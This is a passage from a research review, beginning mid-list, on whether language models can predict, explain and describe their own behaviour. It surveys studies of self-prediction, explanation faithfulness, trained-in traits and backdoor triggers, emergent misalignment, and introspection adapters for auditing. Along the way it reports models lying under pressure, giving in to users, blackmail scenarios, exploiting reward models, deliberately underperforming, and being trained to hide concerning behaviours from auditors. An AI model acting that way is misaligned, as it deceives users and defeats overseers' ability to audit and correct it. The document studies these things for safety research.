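- choosing a wrong exam answer because it earns more points
- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- lying under pressure
- using forbidden tools under pressure
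- breaking an airline's rules as a customer service agent
- handing the airline's customers over to a human
- blackmail, leaking or letting someone die in a fictional company

They tested twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six came from running Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro once each without reasoning and once each with a little reasoning.

Each evaluation measures how often the model shows a behaviour under several conditions. In the test of giving in to users, the conditions are exam subjects. The researchers asked the model 20 questions per subject, disputed its answers, and counted how often it abandoned a correct one. They also asked it to predict that rate. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects, so a model does well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often, even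 if all its estimates are too low. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B did this, predicting that it would never give in.

With only 20 questions per subject, luck affects the measured rates, so even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that such a forecaster could expect. It equals the square root of the measurements' reliability, which is how well two repetitions would agree. If the reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a correlation of 0.24 is 30% of the ceiling. They dropped any set of measurements with a reliability below 0.5.

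To avoid choosing prompts that just happened to give good results, they also tuned the prompts on one part of the data, wrote down thirteen expected outcomes, and then scored the remaining part once. Nine came out as expected, one partly did, and three did not.

The average correlations on this held-out data were:

| Information available | Who makes the prediction, and about whom | Correlation |
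|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | A separate analyst model, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
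| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| The other models' measured rates | Nobody; their average is the prediction | +0.53 |

The rise from +0.04 to +0.24 came from seeing the items rather than from self-knowledge, because models did at least as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" on the same items. A model also had no advantage in using its own measured rates, since the outside analyst made better predictions from them. When models read each other's records, a model predicted no better from its own record than from another's.

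The +0.35 doesn't show that any single model described the target more accurately than the target described itself, because averaging several models' answers cancels out their individual errors. For a fairer test, the researchers compared each model's answers about itself with every model's behaviour. The answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of others. If the answers captured each model's peculiarities, the first correlation should have been much higher than the second.

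That assumes it has peculiarities to know. The researchers estimated the share of a model's reliable variation that is specific to it as

1 − (r ÷ c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling. With r at 0.6 and c at 0.8, the share is about 44%. For exam accuracy the researchers put it at only about 4%, since models find the same subjects hard, so a lack of self-knowledge there means little. For breaking the airline's rules it was about 97%. Even so, predictions that models made about themselves from the opening material had a correlation of only 0.11 with what they did. That test had just seven conditions, though, and it is hard to forecast a long conversation from its first messages.

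After the researchers accounted for what the other models' behaviour predicted, a model's predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with its own behaviour. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, or it could come from a careful reading of the items, which another model might also have managed.

### The favourable bias

Models mostly made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. They also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves. On the test of demographic bias, where neither direction is flattering, their predictions hardly differed. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings.

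A favourable answer is sometimes the more accurate one. When models had only a description of the exam with misleading points, their predictions about themselves were on average 2 points below the measured rates, while their predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. For the forbidden tools, both predictions were too low, by 42 points for themselves and 35 for AI agents in general.

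The bias depends partly on how the question is worded, so it does not show that models are hiding what they know either. When a follow-up experiment changed only the subject of the question from "you" to an AI assistant, the share of answers that were exactly zero fell from 72% to 49%. Models seem to answer questions about "you" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", rather than the estimate they give for AI assistants. More explicit questions also made the denials stronger. One Gemini model predicted an average rate of 75% for the exam behaviour, then 0% once the question spelled out that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points.

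The researchers also borrowed a technique that surveys use for embarrassing subjects. They showed the model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would carry out, so its answer would not reveal which ones. This should have helped if models knew their rates but were reluctant to state them, but the resulting predictions had zero correlation with behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that a model that misreported consistently could produce the same result.

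### Larger models and training on self-records

The frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller models at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was on average only 0.02 higher for frontier models (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement is possible. But where frontier models did predict better, their answers about AI agents in general improved too, and their answers about themselves matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. They seem to have a better theory of how AI assistants behave. The models did little or no reasoning in the experiment, so it doesn't rule out better self-prediction with longer reasoning.

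Training a model on its own record can fail to make its self-descriptions accurate, because the training may also change its behaviour. Suppose a model gives in to users 40% of the time, and its developers train it to output "40" when asked for that rate. If the training also lowers the rate to 25%, the answer is wrong as soon as training ends. The developers can measure again and train it to output "25", but that may change the behaviour again. The process settles only if a round of training leaves the behaviour unchanged.

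*Strangers to Themselves* includes an experiment of this kind with four models. The researchers measured how much more often each model endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". They then trained each model to predict its own rates. All four became much better at predicting this gap on new topics. But the gap itself also changed, by an average of 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B, so Llama's predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

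Training can also bring a model's behaviour closer to its self-description. On the demographic bias test, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. But the correlation between the other models' average rates and Llama's behaviour also rose, by 0.13, even though those averages don't depend on asking Llama anything. Training had made Llama behave more like the other models, so more than half of the improvement might have nothing to do with self-knowledge.

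The gains were also narrow. In another version, the researchers trained models to predict features of their next reply to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its descriptions of its general tendencies barely improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19.

### Explanations of single answers

Knowing how often a model behaves in a certain way is different from explaining a decision it has just made. Researchers have doubted models' explanations of their decisions for years. As Mayne and colleagues recount, from 2023 onwards several groups planted cues in prompts that pushed models towards particular answers, then checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the cues. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* cites this work as evidence that stated reasoning can fail to match the computation behind an answer, and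 adds that later research found the same problem in ordinary prompts without planted cues. These tests depend on a model falling for a trick or making a mistake, which happens less often as models improve. A test that no longer catches any errors can't show that the explanations have become faithful.

Mayne and colleagues measured how much an explanation helps a second model, the predictor, guess the first model's answer to a related question. They turned real records on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and staff turnover, along with moral dilemmas, into questions with two possible answers. Each related question came from a similar record, usually that of a real person who differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids artificial edits that could produce, for instance, a medically impossible patient.

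The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. In an invented example, a model says that a 45-year-old man with chest pain doesn't have heart disease, and explains that his age makes it unlikely. The predictor then guesses the model's answer to a related question, which describes the same man at 65. Over 200 pairs like this, the predictor gets 150 right without the explanations and 164 with them. Accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, and the explanations remove 14 of the 50 errors, so the NSG is 0.28. If the predictor had started with 180 right, the same 14 extra correct guesses would give an NSG of 0.7. Normalising makes easy and hard prediction tasks more comparable, but when few errors remain, a few guesses can change the score a lot.

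Across 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by only 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, though that was 11.0% to 36.5% of the available gain. They achieved the smallest share of that gain on the moral dilemmas (6.0%) and the largest on diabetes (42.8%). Some of the shortfall was unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For one Qwen model, even a predictor that knew its most likely answer to every question would have achieved only 77.8% of the available gain. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so most of its shortfall had other causes.

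After reading the explanation, all five predictors guessed wrong in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers checked whether models were hiding their use of sensitive information such as race or sex. On the income questions, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age, but were more common when they differed in education or occupation, which are central to income. This suggests that the models had trouble describing their main criteria, and there is little sign that they were trying to hide bias.

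An explanation could help the predictor merely because it is a sensible account of the subject. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families. The advantage was largest for GPT-5, at 35.9% against 31.7%, and smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0% against 33.2%. The Gemma models wrote no reasoning before they answered, so their advantage can't come from rereading earlier reasoning.

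Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. The advantage is real but small, since other models' explanations supplied between 88% and 95% of the benefit. It could also arise without the model inspecting its decision process. A model that has learned to weigh blood pressure heavily may mention it in its explanation and rely on it again in the next case. An outside model that has seen only one answer can't identify this habit. The replacement explanations always came from another model family, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations from a closely related model with similar habits would have helped as much.

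### Reports that change with the wording

Models also report how a task is going while they work on it, for example that they are stuck or confident. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, by Stefan Szeider, tests such reports by changing only the language around the task. Szeider reasons that a faithful report should stay the same if the situation does.

Szeider asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data to a program that rejected every submission with a new complaint. With each action, the model had to describe its state and rate its distress from 1 to 7. It could also use a tool that supposedly cleared its internal caches and returned it to a neutral state. The tool only sent back a message that the reset was complete. In a control version, the models had a neutrally described tool that reported that the system was running normally.

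After a model used the reset tool, its distress rating fell by an average of 1.17 points, ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. In one typical case, Opus went from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a rating of 3. None of the runs succeeded, so the improved ratings did not predict success. The models chose when to use the tool, and they might have used it when their ratings had peaked and would have fallen anyway. But they also chose when to use the neutral tool, and their ratings then fell by 0 to 0.57 points.

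The tool's description had the largest effect, lowering the ratings by 1.29 points when paired with a plainer reply from the tool. When Szeider told the models to treat such language as cosmetic and rate only their progress, Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to judge the effect.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written what suited a story about relief while nothing relevant changed inside them. Or the description may have changed their internal state, much as a sugar pill can reduce pain, and they reported the change correctly. We can't tell from their behaviour which is right, so the test doesn't prove that the reports were unfaithful to the models' internal states. It does show that a developer shouldn't use the reports to judge whether a task is going well.

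### How far do the results conflict?

The positive and negative findings are easier to reconcile if we separate usefulness from privileged access. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations are useful, and that most of their usefulness doesn't depend on which model wrote them. *Strangers to Themselves* likewise shows that models can make moderately useful predictions, and that these are about as good when the question doesn't mention the model. The results still differ on whether privileged access gives a small advantage. Mayne and colleagues found one in all five model families, while in *Strangers to Themselves* it was close to zero. However, Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions, whereas *Strangers to Themselves* had between 7 and 33 conditions in each evaluation and could easily have missed an effect of that size.

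The kind of question also matters. Suppose the short-answer model gives the date of a treaty and explains that it left out the background because the user asked only for the date. That explanation could help a reader predict its answer to the next question about a date. But if someone asks how often it writes more than three sentences, it may give a figure that suits chat models in general and be badly wrong. *Strangers to Themselves* offers a hypothesis about why. While a model processes a prompt, its activations contain information about its upcoming reply, but no single conversation contains information about how often it gives in to users across thousands of them. This would explain why Llama learned to predict single replies without getting better at describing its tendencies.

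This explanation is incomplete, because the predictions from exact test items also concerned single cases and showed almost no advantage for the model itself. In those tests, though, models had to forecast their behaviour before acting and could give only a number. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the model had already decided and could name the factors it considered, and the next case was nearly identical. The topics were also less awkward. There is little reason for a model to deny how it weighs blood pressure, and the explanations were least useful on the moral dilemmas.

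Psychologists have long known that people's attitudes predict their actions best when both concern the same specific thing. The donation results fit this pattern, since the models' rankings of recipients predicted the models' advice about those recipients very well but their quiz scores very poorly.

The studies also differed in how much evidence the outsider had. In Mayne and colleagues' comparison, the other model had seen one answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the analyst had a record of the model's behaviour and predicted that behaviour better than the model did, though it was forecasting rates, not explaining answers. A stricter test of privileged access would let an outside model study hundreds of the first model's earlier answers about heart patients before explaining the next one. If the first model's own explanation still helped the predictor more than the outsider's did, the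 outsider's lack of evidence would no longer be a likely reason.

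## Can models describe traits they were trained to have?

When a model explains how it judged a heart patient, researchers can test whether the explanation helps predict the next answer, but they don't know what produced the first one. Fine-tuning lets them check a model's self-description against a trait they chose. They train the model on examples that show the trait, then ask it about itself. If the examples never describe the trait, a model that names it cannot be repeating a sentence from that training. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, point out that building a model to fit a description is much easier than finding the right description for an existing model.

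The check is imperfect because training can instil more or less than the researchers intended, so they have to measure the model's behaviour as well as its self-descriptions.

### Risky choices

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risky options. A typical training example offers a choice between a small certain reward and a 50% chance of a larger one, and the answer is always the gamble. The examples never label the gamble as risky. One of the questions the researchers asked afterwards, quoted by Lindsey, was "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" The model answered that it was risk-seeking.

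In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on openly available models. They trained one model to take risks, another to write insecure code, and others to manipulate a user into saying one of two secret words. The models described their training correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 82% of answers about code, and 72% and 68% of answers about the two words.

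Guessing doesn't explain the results, although the answers to some questions were easy to guess, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" When the researchers gave a model the internal change for the wrong trait, it answered correctly only 10% to 22% of the time.

### One change with two effects

A model might call itself risk-seeking because it has some access to its own disposition, or because training changed its choices and its self-description independently.

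Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what the training had changed inside a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. They measured what the fine-tuned weights added to the activations at 40 points in two texts, a training example and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly all lay along the same line, so fine-tuning had in effect added one fixed vector, whatever the text was about. When they trained such a vector directly and added it to the original model, that model identified itself as risky or safe about as well as the fine-tuned one. For a model trained to be safe, the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering".

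Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a general concept of risk, that training strengthened it, and that it then affected both the gambles and the answers about gambling. If so, "I am risk-seeking" names a real cause of the choices, and a different vector would have produced a different description. But the model could have given this description without examining its choices or noticing that anything had changed. Lindsey, however, takes the result as evidence that such self-descriptions come at least partly from an introspective mechanism.

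The same process could lead the short-answer model to describe itself accurately. If the length penalty strengthened a general concept of brevity, the model might describe itself as brief, but nothing in this process would lead it to mention the penalty.

This explanation works less well for behaviour that depends on a condition. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples but was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a trigger. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results with this test.

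Changes in how a model talks about risk also do not always carry over to its choices. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the vectors that shift self-reports are nearly orthogonal to those that shift behaviour, meaning they have almost nothing in common. Detailed task instructions shifted both self-reports and behaviour, but mostly through their wording. Once the researchers removed the part that matched superficial wording, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

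### Reporting decision weights

"Risk-seeking" is a common phrase for a familiar type of person. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set a harder test by giving models preferences that no one would guess. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. The shopper picks whichever option has the higher total of

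weight × attribute value,

with each attribute rescaled to a common range. Suppose, using just two attributes, that Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 80 and ceiling height −60. A flat that scores 0.4 for area and 0.9 for ceilings gets 32 − 54 = −22. One that scores 0.3 and 0.2 gets 24 − 12 = 12, so Macbeth takes the smaller flat with the low ceilings.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per shopper without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then used new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute and compared its reports with the learned weights, which describe what the model does rather than what the researchers intended. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports had correlations of only 0.10 and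 −0.01 with the same learned weights, so common sense explains little of the result.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the shoppers. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For new shoppers, where the models relied on their existing ideas of what such characters would like, similar training raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The skill therefore extends to preferences that the experiment did not instil, but the researchers tested it only on choices between options with several attributes. Training on self-reports can also change the behaviour they describe, as it did in *Strangers to Themselves*.

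Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training the models to choose might also have taught them to give matching reports. Atkinson and colleagues provide evidence that this doesn't happen automatically. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already chose well when the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25, and further training on choices alone raised that correlation to 0.83. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about equally well without learning to report accurately, and two of them ended up giving reports that were negatively correlated with their choices.

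How well a model can report its learned preferences seems to depend on where in the network they are stored. A 14-billion-parameter model became much better at reporting its preferences when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suggest that the model can put a preference into words only if it is stored early enough for later layers to use.

They also estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones (1 means identical). This suggests that accurate reporting uses some of the same mechanisms as choosing. However, all the accurate reporters were built on one saved version of the 32-billion-parameter model and all the inaccurate ones on an earlier version, so other differences between the versions may have contributed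 to the gap.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even a report based on internal information need not involve self-monitoring. A model uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, but that does not mean it is introspecting. They note that the models in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment may have retrieved stored knowledge about themselves. For example, a model might have stored "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" and used it both to choose a flat and to answer the question. That would not be introspection on their definition, but the answer would still be faithful, because the stored preference would have produced the choice.

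### Misaligned models that call themselves aligned

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models can describe their own emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to reverse the misalignment by training on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, models that gave more harmful answers tended to rate themselves as more misaligned (rank correlation 0.79).

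Training on wrong trivia answers raised average harmfulness to 0.71 and average self-rated misalignment to 0.62, both on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on correct answers, self-rated misalignment fell to 0.14, but harmfulness fell only to 0.43. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models, whose self-ratings made the repair look more effective than it was.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper split. They trained six versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on a different kind of bad data. They showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. To measure conduct, they asked 350 provocative questions ten times each and counted how often at least one of the ten answers was harmful. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1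 70B.

| Training data | Qwen: worst answer harmful | Qwen: says it resembles the misaligned AI | Llama: says it resembles the misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

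The ranges cover all three Qwen versions trained on financial, sports and medical advice. The version trained on security advice was at least as harmful as any of them, but it chose the description of the aligned system every time.

The size of the split depends on how the question is asked. When the models rated or labelled themselves in several formats, the Qwen versions trained on code, security and legal data scored between 0.28 and 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original model. The change therefore appeared on a graded scale but not when the models chose between two descriptions. These scores are also closer to the GPT-4.1 experiment, in which models trained on insecure code gave themselves an average score of 0.36.

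Even the models that correctly called themselves misaligned may have been poor at identifying their own answers. Weckauff and colleagues showed each Qwen version one of its own answers beside an alternative, always pairing a harmful answer with a harmless one, and asked which it would be more likely to write. The version trained on financial advice chose its own harmful answers 99% of the time, but chose its own harmless ones at around the chance rate or below. A model could produce this pattern by choosing the harmful answer regardless of which one it had written. The version trained on insecure code showed the reverse pattern, choosing 97% of its own harmless answers and 14% of its own harmful ones.

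Weckauff and colleagues point out that a malicious character would likely call itself malicious, so a model playing one can give a correct self-report without access to its internal states. That doesn't explain why the other three datasets produced harmful conduct without a matching self-description. In a preliminary analysis, the activation patterns for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly orthogonal in every version, including those whose reports matched their conduct. Harmful behaviour and self-assessment may therefore change together after some kinds of training and separately after others. The researchers do not know which property of the data determines which happens.

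### Training models to describe weight changes

Goel and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make a fine-tuned model describe how it differs from the original. They first created 4,760 small weight changes. Each one made a model bring up a particular topic, but only after a trigger containing a secret three-digit code. One model, given the right code, answered a question about language models by comparing them to basketball players. The known topic served as the correct answer for each weight change. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the changes and tested it on the other 100 by asking, "What topic were you trained on?"

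An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. With the adapter, a small Qwen model averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 without it. The adapter also worked when the researchers hid the topics behind a new kind of trigger, an invisible space character. In a second experiment, each weight change came from 100 stories based on one news headline, and the model had to recover the headline. A separate adapter scored 4.22.

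Neither adapter worked on the other's task. The one trained on topics scored 1.25 on headlines, and the one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on topics. The researchers also trained adapters to report the secret code, but they failed on all 100 test cases in each of five models. They suggest that finding a trigger is harder than naming a topic because the model would have to work backwards from its ability to recognise the trigger, whereas to name a topic it only has to start producing the hidden behaviour.

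Later work generalised more broadly. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and hundreds of variants with behaviours ranging from harmless quirks to dangerous advice. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each had one of 14 concerning behaviours and had been trained not to confess it. An AI investigator using the adapter included the right behaviour among its ten guesses in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Adding a single vector to a smaller model also drew out some correct descriptions, which suggests that much of the information was already in the model.

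One test model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Across 100 questions, it reported 16 of 52 such habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported the aim behind all of them, which was to raise its reward score. An auditor would have had a useful list of behaviours but not the reason for them.

False reports are a serious problem. Models that lack the behaviours the adapter learned to report tend to report some of them anyway. Two models that deliberately underperformed mentioned something like deliberate underperformance in 33% of their answers, but comparison models that did not underperform also did so in 15.8% of theirs, so such an answer is only about twice as likely when it is true.

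### Task-specific self-reports

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train a new adapter for each model they want to examine. This requires the model's fine-tuning data but not a collection of other models. They derive a pattern for the learned behaviour from the model's activations on that data and on ordinary prompts, much as Anthropic's researchers did for sycophancy. They then train the adapter to keep this pattern active while the model answers questions about itself. Another part of the training stops the model from simply performing the behaviour, for example by answering in French when it should report that it switches to French.

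The study tested seven hidden behaviours and a control model with none. Each model answered 100 general questions about its behaviour five times each, and none of the questions mentioned the hidden trait. An AI judge compared the answers with a one-sentence description of the trait, and a question counted as a hit if at least one of its five answers matched. This measure is generous, because if each answer had an independent 20% chance of matching, the hit rate would be about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

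The new method's hit rate averaged 66% across the eight models, compared with 39% for the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues. That adapter's hit rate varied widely, from 100% on a model that inserts French phrases into English replies to 0% on one that switches to French entirely. False descriptions of distinctive behaviour made up 29% of all answers with the new method and 59% with the older one.

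The control model had only learned to give thorough answers, a tendency many chat models share. Its hit rate was 55% without any adapter and 72% with the new one. The older adapter lowered the rate to 36% and mostly produced invented quirks.

The method uses the fine-tuning data, so the adapter might just be summarising it. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this by applying the adapter to the French-switching model at five stages of training. The hit rate was at most 8% while the model was still poor at following its trigger, and rose above 50% once the model had mostly learned to follow it. The data was the same throughout, so the reports depended on what the model had learned.

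There is less evidence that the reports reveal things an analyst couldn't infer from the data. One model, trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, reported in general terms that it says untrue things, but anyone who read the training examples could have guessed that. A better test is a model that was trained only to respond to numbers with the former German names of cities, and then began to bring up German nationalism. The judge found a general description of this tendency in 13 of 500 answers, compared with 37 for the older adapter. These counts may be too high, since independent raters agreed with the judge on only about 30% of the answers it had classed as general.

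The scoring also ignores when the behaviour occurs. Models often named the right behaviour but made up the condition. For instance, they claimed to switch to French when a user greets them in Spanish, although the real trigger was a special marker in the prompt. Such answers count as correct, even though they would mislead a reader about what triggers the behaviour.

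## Can a self-description reproduce the behaviour in another model?

Researchers have no known correct answers against which to check a model's description of its ordinary preferences, as they do for a trait they chose and trained in. They can still run a plug-in test of the whole self-description, in which they put it into another model's prompt and see whether that model starts to make the same choices as the first.

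Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) tested this on ten models from nine developers in *The Quine Test*. A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code. The equivalent for a language model would be a text from which another model could reproduce the first model's behaviour. The paper starts from the writer Douglas Hofstadter's view that a self is a kind of self-description. The experiment also bears on the theory that the Assistant is a character. If words can specify that character, the model playing it seems well placed to write them.

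### The questions and the descriptions

The researchers measured preferences with 110 questions, some about culture and some about the model itself. Each question had two options and asked for a one-letter answer. Every model answered each question four times, twice with the options in each order, because some models choose largely by position. In a pilot with 40 questions, Llama 3.1 8B was consistent across both orders on only 22.5% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 57.5%. The researchers required 70% consistency, which excluded both models, so the results apply to models with fairly stable preferences.

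Each model then wrote descriptions of itself of about 100, 500 and 2,000 words. The first prompt covered the model's values, preferences, personality and way of deciding. The second added that the text would become another system's prompt and should make that system choose exactly as the original model would. Hermes 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, at first refused the second request at the two longer lengths, although it described itself when the prompt didn't include the purpose.

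The researchers placed each description in the system prompt of another model, the receiver, where it replaced the line "You are a helpful assistant." They swapped descriptions within three groups of three models, and between Hermes 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, which share a base model. This made 20 combinations of author and receiver.

### Measuring fidelity

For one question, let *p* be the share of the author's answers that choose option A, and *q* the receiver's share. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two are:

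D = H((p + q) ÷ 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) ÷ 2,

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

H measures how uncertain a choice is. It equals 0 when the model always chooses the same option and 1 when it splits its answers evenly. The fidelity of a receiver to an author is 1 minus the average of D over all questions.

Suppose the author always picks A and the receiver picks A half the time. Then H(p) is 0 and H(q) is 1, so their average is 0.5. The midpoint of the two shares is 0.75, and H(0.75) is about 0.81. The divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, and the fidelity on this question is 0.69. If the receiver always picked B instead, the fidelity would be 0.

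Small differences reduce fidelity very little. An author that picks A 75% of the time and a receiver that picks it 50% of the time have a fidelity of 0.95. Average fidelity can therefore be high even when the two models disagree on many questions. In one pair with a fidelity of 0.92, the models' majority choices matched on 82% of the questions, and in another with a fidelity of 0.81, they matched on 70%.

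A model that answers the same questions again under the same generic prompt has an average fidelity of 0.979 to its own earlier answers, short of 1 because its answers are partly random. Two different models under the generic prompt have a fidelity of about 0.89 to each other. The transfer gain is a model's fidelity to the description's author with the description in its prompt, minus its fidelity with the generic prompt. For example, GLM-4.5-Air had a fidelity of 0.886 to DeepSeek-V3 with the generic prompt. With DeepSeek's 500-word self-description, its fidelity fell to 0.831, a transfer gain of −0.055.

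### No average gain

The average gain was slightly negative for every kind of self-description. The table also includes the other texts that the researchers tried for comparison.

| Text given to the receiver | Average transfer gain | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description, about 100 words | −0.014 | 20 |
| Self-description, about 500 words | −0.018 | 20 |
| Self-description, about 2,000 words | −0.013 | 20 |
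| 500 words, written to run another model | −0.017 | 20 |
| 500 words, reworded by another model | −0.007 | 6 |
| 500 words, plus an instruction to answer as the entity described | −0.013 | 6 |
| 500 words, best text after five rounds of optimisation | −0.033 | 6 |
| Unrelated prose, about 500 words | −0.010 | 20 |
| 50–57 of the author's answers to other questions | −0.008 | 6 |
| The author's answers to the test questions | +0.097 | 6 |

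Across the 20 pairs, receivers started at 0.892 and a perfect copy of the author would score about 0.979, so a description could add only about 0.087. The experiment was still precise enough to detect a much smaller effect. For every self-description placed in the system prompt, the data rule out an average gain of 0.01, about a ninth of the possible improvement.

The narrow range has a larger effect on which descriptions can score well. The receivers are chat assistants too, so a description that correctly calls its author honest, helpful and careful already fits them too. Only details on which assistants differ can raise the score. The unrelated prose shows that any text also disturbs the receiver's behaviour a little, and a useful detail has to outweigh that disturbance.

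These limits on the gain account for chance in the choice of questions, but not for variation in the models or descriptions. Rewriting a description can change the result for a single pair. When three of the models rewrote their 500-word descriptions, fidelity changed by 0.022 on average, more than most of the average gains in the table.

One pair was an exception to the general failure. DeepSeek-V3 moved 0.065 closer to Grok 4.3 when given Grok's 500-word description. It also moved closer with a 2,000-word version, with a reworded version, and when the description was in the user's message instead of the system prompt, so the result was probably not luck. The two models started far apart, at 0.828, which left more room to move closer, but Grok moved 0.057 further away when given DeepSeek's description. Outside the runs that listed the author's test answers, every clearly positive result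 for ordinary preferences had DeepSeek as the receiver. The result may therefore depend on how DeepSeek responds to such texts and have little to do with the quality of Grok's description.

### How the descriptions changed the receivers

The self-descriptions changed the receiver model's choices, but usually made them less like the author model's. A 500-word self-description changed the receiver's probability of choosing an option by an average of 0.119 per question, compared with 0.094 for unrelated prose of the same length and 0.044 for repeating the questions. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the receiver ended further from the author's choices than it had started, on a measure that gives large gaps extra weight.

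Each receiver tended to shift in its own way, whichever model had written the description. Within one receiver, the shifts produced by different models' descriptions had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.29 for shifts from unrelated prose. Babu and colleagues also checked which of the other two models in its group the receiver had moved towards more. In 46 of 96 cases it was the model that had written the description, close to the 48 expected by chance.

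In a more sensitive comparison, receivers were 0.006 closer to an author when given that author's description than when given a third model's. The descriptions therefore do carry some information about the model that wrote them, but very little, which fits the finding in *Strangers to Themselves* that models' accounts of themselves are largely generic.

In an exploratory breakdown by topic, the gain from a self-description was −0.036 on questions about the model itself and +0.030 on ten questions about culture. With so few questions per topic, the positive figure could easily be chance, but the negative one does not support the idea that models describe themselves best on questions about themselves.

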